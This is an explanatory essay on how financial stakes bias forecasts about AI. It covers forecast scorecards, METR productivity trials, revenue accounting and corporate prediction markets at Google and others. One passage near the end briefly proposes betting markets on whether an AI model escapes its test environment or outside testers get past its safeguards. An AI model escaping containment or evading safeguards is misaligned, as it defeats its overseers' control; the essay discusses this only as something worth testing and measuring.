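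Doubts about AI's capabilities are the most hidden. Everyone who signed in July accepted that AI was improving fast, so an employee who privately thought progress was about to stall had no reason to add her name. If she had spoken up alone, no chief executive would have backed her. Voicing this doubt could lower the value of her colleagues' shares as well as her own. If she resigned over it, she would probably just take another job, and a post about her reasons would be unlikely to match Coxon's, which Mills reports got more than 115 million views.

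## Forecasts of AI progress by insiders and outsiders

AI company staff rarely voice doubts about AI's capabilities, so outsiders may wonder how far to trust the companies' optimism. They can check by comparing old predictions with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by AI company leaders, AI experts, superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events), the public and himself.

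Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders, who have the largest financial stakes, were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd thinks anyone who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have been fairly accurate.

Some of the forecasts came from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025, which asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

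| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

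Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI appears to have solved one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, who also doubted Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

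Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and neither depends on having a financial stake. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. A score that doubles every six months rises from 2% to 32% in two years, but a forecaster who sees it go from 2% to 4% and keeps adding two points every six months expects only 10%.

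### Limits of the scoring

Todd's results are good evidence that outsiders underestimated AI, but they rest on fewer independent tests than the table suggests. Nearly every forecast depended on whether the fast trend would continue, so a forecaster who got that wrong would be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, much as the battery engineers' opinions all moved with one share price.

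The scoring also covers only one period, when progress was fast. Someone who always predicts fast progress would have scored well even if they knew nothing. To tell knowledge from habitual optimism, a scorer would need to look at a period when progress slowed and check whether company leaders noticed before anyone else.

Forecasters did better on AI's effects on ordinary life than on benchmarks, though benchmarks are easier to score. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and he reports that they were right. Todd has argued since March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030, so a finding that AI was underrated helps his reputation. He reports his mistakes in both directions, though. For the end of 2026, he predicted $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies, which he now thinks may have been too high.

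Company leaders tend to make predictions in interviews and essays, often without a probability or an exact test, so their score depends on which remarks are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the "loudest" ones. By mid-August it had settled five predictions. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

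Five predictions are too few to show how accurate company leaders are in general. The two scoring methods also treat lateness differently. A prediction that comes true eight months late is a miss in the ledger but falls within Todd's allowance of six to 18 months. Todd's method is more useful for judging whether a technology is failing, because a technology that arrives late has still worked. A business that hired or fired people based on the predicted date would prefer the ledger.

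Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, has published a more thorough check on his own work. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and AI rapidly overtakes people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. They could have reported 75% or 84% by averaging the predictions differently, but they judged the less flattering method to be better. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

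The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can overrate AI without having a financial stake in it. Between February and June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

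The developers, however, believed that AI had made them faster. In a later survey report, METR (2026) puts their average error at 40 percentage points, which implies that they believed the speedup was about 20%. METR paid them $150 an hour regardless of how the tasks went, so money probably doesn't explain the error. Perhaps the work felt easier with AI. Even someone who uses a product every day and reports sincerely can be wrong about whether it helps or hinders them.

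That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the developers who expected most from AI were reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

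A hypothetical developer has ten tasks. Six take him ten hours each with or without AI. The other four each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts his total from 140 hours to 68, but if he submits only the first six tasks, the trial will show no effect. Self-selection usually fills a group with optimists, but in METR's second trial it removed them, which probably reduced the measured benefit of AI.

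People's own estimates remained much higher. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Value allows for time spent on unimportant tasks that AI makes easy. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see finished work from only two, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

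Records of how people used AI also need careful reading. METR (2026) studied seven of its own technical staff and estimated that a coding agent made the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times faster. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the overall gain, because saving time on those tasks doesn't multiply the value of the rest of their work.

A more recent experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids much of the sorting by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning which AI model they use. Participants had eight hours to make a program for adapting AI models run faster. With Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot doesn't show how either model compares with working without AI, but it makes it hard to believe that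 the slowdown of early 2025 still holds. The developers in the first trial misjudged how AI was affecting their work at the time, but their expectations of where it was heading were much more accurate.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but not all of the gain reached the firms' output. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review each change and sent more changes back for revision. An executive's report that his programmers are twice as fast may therefore be true but matter less than investors suppose.

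Outsiders can rarely check AI companies' claims about how much AI speeds up their own research. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this question between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

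METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR remained free to publish its main conclusions. It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred, because a high estimate of acceleration might both impress investors and alarm regulators. Anyone correcting for the company's motive would first have to guess which of these it cared about more.

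### Seventy billion dollars or fifty

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent period's sales projected over a whole year, had reached $70 billion. In October the figure turned out to be about $50 billion. OpenAI gave investors the lower figure itself, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

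Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the $20 billion difference to accounting. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share on certain sales of this kind. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so somebody raised OpenAI's number to match Anthropic's method, and the press reported the higher number without explaining the adjustment. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

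The public heard a revenue figure 40% higher than the one OpenAI would have recorded, though this didn't require anyone to lie. The higher figure suited people who owned OpenAI shares, which was a reason to ask how they had counted but not to think that revenue was falling. Even the corrected figure was large compared with the forecasts in Todd's table.

The two accounting methods raise a question about Todd's revenue result, because Anthropic's total includes its partners' share. By September, annualized revenue was about $65 billion at Anthropic and almost $50 billion at OpenAI, or roughly $115 billion together. Excluding the partners' share would lower that total to the $90 billion that superforecasters expected by December only if the share were about $25 billion, or nearly two-fifths of Anthropic's revenue. That seems unlikely, so the forecasters were probably too cautious by either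 method.

### Research with industry ties

Many authors of academic studies work for the AI industry, so these studies are not always an independent alternative to interested forecasts and company figures. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. In 27.65% of them, at least one author listed a company affiliation. The share rose to more than a third in 2024. It was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, and 18% at smaller workshops. Only 2.68% of the papers were written entirely by company authors, so most of the papers with company ties were collaborations with universities.

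Papers list their authors' affiliations but may not disclose shares, grants or consulting fees. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the association behind the field's main conferences doesn't require a statement of conflicts of interest, although academic journals ask the same authors for one. The number of papers that omit a financial tie is therefore unknown, and the 27.65% counts only people whose listed employer reveals one. A useful disclosure can be short. In a few lines, Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms names the company that supplied the data and explains that the company checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

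Bosten and Kleinberg did not test whether company authors reach different conclusions, and they do not treat a conflict of interest as proof of bias. Evidence from other fields does give some reason to worry, though. They cite an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as independently funded ones to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

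*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how industry funding can bias research without anyone faking a result. A company can fund researchers who already hold opinions convenient to it and then leave them alone. Each researcher is sincere, and the company influences the research only by selecting whose work gets done.

Companies can also hold good news and bad news to different standards. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to well-being, they accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter test. In one of them, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. After a correction for the number of outcomes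 tested, the figure for chance was 7.6%. The researchers treated the result as not significant, though it would have met the 10% threshold Meta used for benefits. Strict corrections are good practice when a study tests many outcomes, so the problem is the lenient standard for benefits.

A party with a financial stake can also make accurate forecasts and keep them private. From the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company that became ExxonMobil predicted global warming with remarkable accuracy, but the company didn't disclose their predictions. Those forecasts would have been excellent evidence despite the company's financial stake.

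### What sceptics stand to lose

Doubters have stakes too. An investor who has sold AI shares short makes money if confidence falls. A commentator who has predicted for years that AI is about to stall may lose readers if it doesn't, and admitting the mistake would damage his reputation. Short sellers who publish reports often disclose their bets, but nobody has to disclose that their reputation depends on a prediction.

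Professional forecasters have a more direct interest, because AI may replace them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the result, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute compared the latest models with human forecasts made in 2024, which is a reasonable criticism of the method.

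A live contest is better evidence than either side's motives. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. The margin had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the four highest individual places in the 2026 contest. Good Judgment had found a real weakness in the test, but by then the human lead it was defending had nearly disappeared, at least on Metaculus's questions.

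Superforecasters recognized this despite their financial interest. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's finding that their median forecast had AI beating the benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. On most of Todd's questions, superforecasters were among the slowest to expect progress, but they were the most optimistic about AI in forecasting, where they had the most to lose. Presumably they knew how much of their work a machine could copy, and this knowledge influenced their forecasts more than the threat to their income did.

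A forecaster's stake can also change direction. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he retracts this claim and discloses that he has been working with an AI forecasting company. A reader who judged only by motive would discount both his earlier doubt, because he was competing with the bots, and his current praise. The leaderboard he cites, on which bots held five of the top ten places, is better evidence of whether he was right to change his mind.

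### Judging a forecaster by the record

A company leader's financial stake in AI is a reason to give their forecasts less weight, but not to believe the opposite. Leaders' optimism would be evidence of slow progress only if they were more optimistic before slow periods than before fast ones. If they are equally optimistic before both, their forecasts are worthless and outsiders should ignore them. If they are even slightly more optimistic before fast periods, their optimism is some evidence of fast progress.

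A chief executive's shareholding suggests which way his forecasts are likely to err, but not how far. Readers can measure the error by comparing past dated forecasts with what happened, and then correct for it. Todd does this when he turns a forecast of six months into a range of six to 18 months.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. If someone gives an event a probability *p*, the score is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't, and lower averages are better. Suppose an AI executive gives each of ten predictions a 90% chance, a sceptic gives each of them 20%, and six come true. The executive's average score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, and the sceptic's is (6 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.40, so the executive did better despite being too confident. Someone who lowered the executive's 90% to 60% would have scored 0.24, better than either.

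The International Business Times UK reported that on 10 November 2026 Elon Musk called his company's unreleased Grok 4.8 model "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders can usually give such a concession more weight than praise, but Musk risked fairly little by making it, since independent testers would have compared the models soon after release. His frankness about one model may also make people readier to believe him about the next.

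Musk predicted in the same remarks that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, which means by about 10 February 2027 at the latest. His financial stake is a reason for caution. His failed prediction about AI smarter than any human is a better reason, because it shows that he has been too early before. A careful reader might wait until the summer before concluding that he was wrong about more than the date. But Musk did not name a test that Grok 5 would have to win, so he could later pick whichever comparison suits him.

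## Prediction markets inside companies

A chief executive who publicly forecasts a launch date has to consider the company's share price. His staff may know the date is unrealistic, but few of them will contradict him under their own names. Some companies have let employees bet on such questions in an internal prediction market, where they trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Managers can read the price as a probability. If a contract that pays one token sells for 0.3 tokens, the traders as a group put the chance of the event at about 30%.

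### How an internal market runs

A prediction market needs a question that anyone can settle by a fixed date, such as whether a product will leave testing by 30 September. When Google opened a market to its staff in 2005, it gave every trader the same amount of play money, called Goobles, at the start of each quarter. At the end of the quarter, a contract on the right answer was worth one Gooble and the other contracts were worth nothing (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, 2008). Google then exchanged Goobles for raffle tickets, so a trader with twice as many Goobles had twice the chance of a prize. A single prize for the richest trader would have encouraged wild bets on unlikely outcomes.

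The company also decides who may trade and whether colleagues can see traders' names. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, point out that betting anonymously is a less threatening way to reveal a doubt than speaking up, but that making the anonymity credible takes extra work. As with anonymous hotlines, hiding a name gives little protection if only a few people could know the fact behind the bet.

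Google's traders bought from and sold to one another. In a small market, someone who wants to trade may find nobody on the other side, so other companies use software that always quotes a price. A common formula, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, sets the price of an "on time" contract at

*p* = e^(*x*/*b*) / [e^(*x*/*b*) + e^(*y*/*b*)],

where *x* and *y* are the numbers of "on time" and "late" contracts that the software has sold, and *b* controls how slowly the price moves. A "late" contract costs 1 − *p*.

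In an invented example, a manager reports that an app will launch on time. The market opens at 50%, with *b* set to 100. An engineer who knows that the app has not passed its security review puts the chance of an on-time launch at 30%. She buys 85 "late" contracts for about 51 tokens, which moves the price of "on time" to 30%. If the launch is late she collects 85 tokens, and if it is on time she loses her 51. She stops there because the next "late" contract would cost more than the 0.7 tokens she thinks it is worth. The manager can see from the price that someone doubts the launch will be on time, but can't see who.

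The Brier score, or squared error, can compare the two forecasts if we read the manager's "on time" as a probability of 100%.

| Outcome | Manager (100%) | Market (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 | 0.49 |
| Late | 1 | 0.09 |

One launch cannot show whether the manager or the market forecasts better, because a price of 30% implies that about three in ten such launches will be on time. If three out of ten are on time, the manager's average score is 0.70 and the market's is 0.21, where lower is better. The manager would score better only if more than 65% were on time.

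### Results at Google, Ford and Firm X

Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and Firm X, an anonymous producer of basic materials, in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). A 2013 draft of the paper identifies Firm X as Koch Industries and describes how each market worked.

| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | Hand-picked staff |
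| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Reward | $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

Ford is the toughest comparison, because it employs experts to forecast weekly sales and relies on their forecasts when it orders parts. Over 13 weeks and six vehicle lines, the market's squared error was 25% lower than the experts', which makes its typical error about 14% smaller. The result is promising but could be due to chance (*p* = 0.104). The best combination of the two forecasts gave the experts some weight, so they knew things that the traders did not. The title of Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* slightly overstates the Ford result.

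Neither Google nor Firm X had formal forecasts to compare with its prediction market, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred what an in-house expert at each company expected from the ranges he chose when he helped write the question. The market's squared error was 27% lower than the expert's at Google and 8% to 9% lower at Firm X. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the inferred forecasts were a weaker test than formal ones would have been, and the expert may not have tried very hard when he chose the ranges.

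Cowgill helped create Google's market and later received financial support from the company, though he and his colleagues also documented the market's faults in detail.

### Optimism in Google's prices

The main fault of Google's internal prediction markets was that traders were too optimistic about the company. Cowgill and colleagues found that, on questions with two possible answers, traders priced the better outcome for Google at 46% on average, but it happened only about 20% of the time, counting each trade equally. Across all the questions they could classify, traders overpriced good outcomes by about 10 percentage points.

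The bias was strongest in bets on whether staff would finish projects on time. It also followed Google's share price. After the shares rose by 2% in a day, traders overpriced good outcomes by a further 4.4 points, but the effect faded after a day. It should have lasted if the shares had risen because of real progress on Google's projects. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the effect to company-wide swings in mood.

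Newly hired Google employees were more optimistic than others. Most had come straight from university and may have taken the company's goals as forecasts, though Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time.

These results are unusually direct evidence that a financial stake can bias even a prediction market meant to correct for that bias. Google's traders could win prizes for accuracy, yet they bet more optimistically on deadlines when the company's share price rose, even though one day's share price has almost no bearing on whether an engineer finishes her work. The prizes were small, at $25 to $100 a quarter for each active trader, whereas an employee with $50,000 in shares gains $1,000 when the price rises by 2%. However, nobody compared traders who held many shares with traders who held few, so loyalty or pride may account for much of the effect.

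Some of the optimism may have been strategic. Members of a project team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades, and they tended to bet that their project would succeed. They may have wanted to impress management or overrated their own team. Strategy explains the daily swings in optimism less convincingly, because an employee who wanted to impress management would have the same motive on bad days.

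More experienced traders bet against the optimistic prices and earned higher returns. Traders who did badly were less likely to trade the next quarter, and by the end of the period the optimistic bias had essentially disappeared. This took Google more than two years and hundreds of questions, and a start-up with one crucial product does not have that much time or that many questions to bet on.

Firm X's market showed almost no bias from the start. Its questions were about outside events such as commodity prices and elections, so no trader was betting on a colleague's work. The draft found strong optimism at Ford about new car features. Staff bet on whether focus groups would like each feature, and those that divided the staff never won enough support from the focus groups. Ford still found the market useful and dropped plans for an in-car vacuum cleaner and a branded bike carrier partly because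 of the trading.

A market with many traders may contain few independent opinions, and its price may reflect the shared view of a few colleagues who sit together. Cowgill and colleagues used records of where Google's employees sat and found that people within a few feet of each other made similar bets. If a colleague ten feet away held a contract, a trader was 12% to 20% more likely to buy it than to sell it. Employees moved desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could check whether like-minded people had chosen to sit together. They found that employees' bets became similar only after they became neighbours.

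### Markets that exposed a doomed schedule

Supporters of internal markets often cite Gerhard Ortner's 1998 study of a software project at the German company Siemens. The traders concluded that Siemens would certainly miss the deadline, even though its planning tools suggested it could finish on time. According to a summary that Yagudin and colleagues quote, the market used real money and had at most a few dozen traders. The case is encouraging, but it is one project, most people know it only through short summaries, and fewer people would still cite it if the market had been wrong.

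The evidence from Microsoft is weaker than the evidence from Siemens. Microsoft used internal markets to predict schedules, among other things, and an internal document lists the advantages and disadvantages the company observed. Yagudin and colleagues consider this document more honest than the academic literature, but it does not report that a market exposed a doomed project, as one did at Siemens.

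A case at Google has better support, though it concerned a job vacancy rather than a product. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive to lead a new team, and traders gave it very poor odds of filling the post. A senior manager told a company-wide meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and the audience laughed. Management then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter. The account is more reliable than a rumour because Cowgill worked at Google at the time, but nobody can show that the market caused the change.

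The Google case also shows a problem with scoring. Suppose traders price a goal at 30%, managers see the price and fix the problem, and the company meets the goal. The market then gets a poor score of 0.49, even though its forecast helped the company meet the goal.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it had forecast problems with a project. One of the projects became a debacle that most readers would recognise. The researchers could not name the companies, so nobody else can check these accounts, and they do not say how many markets forecast problems without being shut down or restricted.

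### Why companies dropped their markets

The four shutdowns suggest that managers shut down prediction markets because they dislike the forecasts. A manager may prefer that nobody measures a project's chances before it ends, so that he can blame a failure on bad luck. He may also already know about the problem, in which case the market mainly reveals it to his employees.

Listed companies also have a legal reason to avoid markets on their most important products. If traders in an internal market conclude that such a product will fail, the market price is inside information. The company may then have to restrict its employees' share trading or tell shareholders early. Google avoided this by running no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions. This excluded the questions on which a financial stake would matter most.

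Google's own two markets declined for more ordinary reasons. Schwarz, who built the second, tells their history in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. The first, Prophit, attracted about a fifth of Google's employees over three years. Its creators saw it mainly as a trial for a public product, but US gambling law stood in the way. Google lobbied a federal regulator to oversee such markets, but after the 2008 financial crisis few politicians wanted to loosen financial rules. The core team left one by one, and Prophit closed in 2011. Cowgill later wrote to the others that they should have treated the internal version as a product in its own right.

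Before he built the second market, Schwarz tried a prototype at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. Its teams disagreed about which projects would do most to prevent collisions, and he asked engineers to bet on the company's safety measures. A vice president agreed that the forecasts would help divisions share information, but said his own division aimed to restrict it. A company that hides its numbers from most of its staff loses much of the benefit of asking them for forecasts, because they can't forecast numbers they aren't allowed to see.

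Schwarz returned to Google and launched Gleangen in April 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had placed a bet, roughly ten times as many as had used Prophit. He offered it to the teams that forecast how much computing equipment Google should buy, whose mistakes could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most managers accepted that it would make their forecasts more accurate, but accuracy was not their top priority. The company rewarded them for a process that other teams could follow and adjust, and the forecasts also helped determine which parts of the business got scarce equipment. Gleangen was still running in August 2024. Schwarz now runs a forecasting company, so he has some interest in the reputation of prediction markets, but he blames much of Gleangen's slow progress on his own failure to learn what managers needed.

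Thin trading was a constant worry even with so many users. Schwarz wrote more than a thousand questions in 18 months and struggled to attract enough bets on those about Google's main businesses. When a question has only five traders, one overconfident person can set the price until she runs out of tokens. More traders would help, but their time is expensive. Yagudin and colleagues estimate that a market on one question might take 20 employees one to four hours each, at $50 to $500 an hour, for a total of $1,000 to $40,000. They advise most companies against internal markets. They sell forecasts and list their own firm among the alternatives, but several of their objections match Schwarz's experience.

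Employees can also influence the outcomes they bet on. Suppose an engineer would lose $10,000 on her shares if a launch slipped. A bet that pays her $10,000 if the launch is late cancels that loss, so she no longer has a financial reason to hide her doubts. If the bet pays $30,000, she gains $20,000 from a delay that she may be able to cause. A $50 raffle prize is too small to motivate sabotage, but it also gives her little reason to reveal what she knows. A company could ban the project team from betting against its own project, but this would exclude the people who know most about it.

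### AI companies and public markets

Little information is public about prediction markets inside frontier AI companies. In 2022, Google ran a contest about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on Gleangen, its internal prediction market. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months into the contest. Schwarz, who wrote the questions, recalls that the release surprised employees close to Google's own models much less than it surprised management. But his questions were about Google's plans, such as when it would add a language model to Gmail. Executives would have learned more from bets on what Microsoft and OpenAI would do next. Questions about competitors also avoid most of the office politics, because a rival's missed deadline doesn't embarrass any manager.

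In 2024 an Anthropic employee announced that the company had started an internal market with a "focus on decision-makers". Schwarz, writing that November, had no results from it to report.

An internal prediction market could reveal employees' hidden doubts about a model's capabilities. An employee who expects the next model to disappoint could bet that it will not reach a particular test score by March, and colleagues would see the price fall without learning who had moved it. But most of the traders would hold equity, and Google's experience suggests that the price would be too high, at least at first. Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic would also have to treat a low price on its next model as inside information.

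Some employees have taken their knowledge to public prediction markets, where they can win far more than a raffle prize. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential search data to bet on Polymarket. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million and made $1.2 million. He bet on which people Google would name as its most searched of 2025, and Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026) reports that Polymarket's odds on the eventual winner had been close to zero. Google put him on leave. The charges, which remain allegations, are the first of their kind against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

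OpenAI has fired an employee for using its confidential information on public prediction markets. The company named neither the person nor the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired's report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the employee was betting on good news or bad. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* reported in November 2026 that Apple had set out its own limits on employee participation in a filing.

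Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the public prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi have courted traders with inside information, arguing that they make prices more informative. Any single well-informed bet does so, but the suspicion that insiders are trading can drive everyone else away. Yagudin and colleagues repeat a story that a market on the first season of the television show Survivor collapsed once the production crew found it. An internal market has less of this problem because everyone who trades there is an insider and knows that the others are too.

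The Google engineer allegedly profited from a list of popular searches, so the charges are a poor example of employees revealing private doubts. An employee who bet publicly that her company's technology would fail could lose her job and face prosecution, whereas whistleblower laws protect some reports to regulators.

### Why launch dates suit a market and catastrophes do not

Yagudin and colleagues argue that traders want questions that are clearly defined, will resolve soon and are unlikely to end without an answer. Whether a product will be on sale by 30 September is such a question. Traders who bet correctly are paid within months, and the company can learn from dozens of similar questions how far to trust the market price.

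A catastrophe caused by AI is hard to define, may be decades away and may never happen. Nobody could collect on a contract that pays out if AI kills everyone, so its price would stay near zero even if traders thought the event was likely.

A contract on a disaster that people survive can still pay out, but if the payout is years away, the price can stay too high. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a major AI accident happens within ten years, and it trades at 3 cents. A trader who is certain that no accident will happen can sell it at that price, but she has to put up the other 97 cents as security. She earns 3 cents in ten years, or about 0.3% a year, which is less than she would earn in a savings account. Because traders have little reason to correct the price, it could reflect a real danger or just a lack of interest in the market.

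Scoring rare events is also very slow. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The second term is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. For a launch with a true chance of 30%, a manager who is certain of success has a penalty of 0.7², or 0.49, and a few launches will show that he is overconfident. For a disaster with a true chance of 1% a year, an executive who says it cannot happen has a penalty of 0.01², or 0.0001. His forecast would look perfect in most decades, and a careful colleague who said 1% would look slightly worse until the year of the disaster.

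A company can improve on this by asking about nearer-term events that would make a catastrophe more likely. Staff could bet on whether a model will escape its test environment before the end of the quarter, or whether outside testers will get past its safeguards within a week. OpenAI's traders could have won or lost on the first of these questions in the summer of 2026. These markets work only if somebody looks for the failure. If nobody tests the safeguards, the question about them will resolve as "no", so traders can win by predicting that nobody will test them.

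## Red teams and outside reviewers

People learn little from a bet on whether a model's safeguards will hold unless somebody tries to break them. Organisations often assign that job. A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred plan regardless of personal opinion, and a red team looks for flaws in a plan or product. Both roles protect people with a stake, because colleagues can't easily call someone disloyal for criticism that is part of the job. In Bénabou's model, appointing a devil's advocate makes denial less worthwhile from the start. It is less clear whether an appointed critic leads others to voice their own doubts.

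### Assigned and sincere dissent

In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk pooled laboratory experiments in which people worked on business problems. Some participants received only an expert's recommendation, while others also received a critique of it from a devil's advocate. Those who saw the critique made better decisions on average. The evidence was weaker for a method in which the critic presents a complete alternative plan based on opposite assumptions.

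Schwenk's comparison shows that assigned criticism is better than none, but not that it works as well as sincere disagreement. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Participants faced either someone who seemed to disagree sincerely or someone playing devil's advocate. The role had three versions, which differed in what the others knew about the role-player's own opinion. Sincere dissent prompted more and better ideas than any of the three. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the opinion they already held. They may have felt that they had heard the other side and could stop worrying about it.

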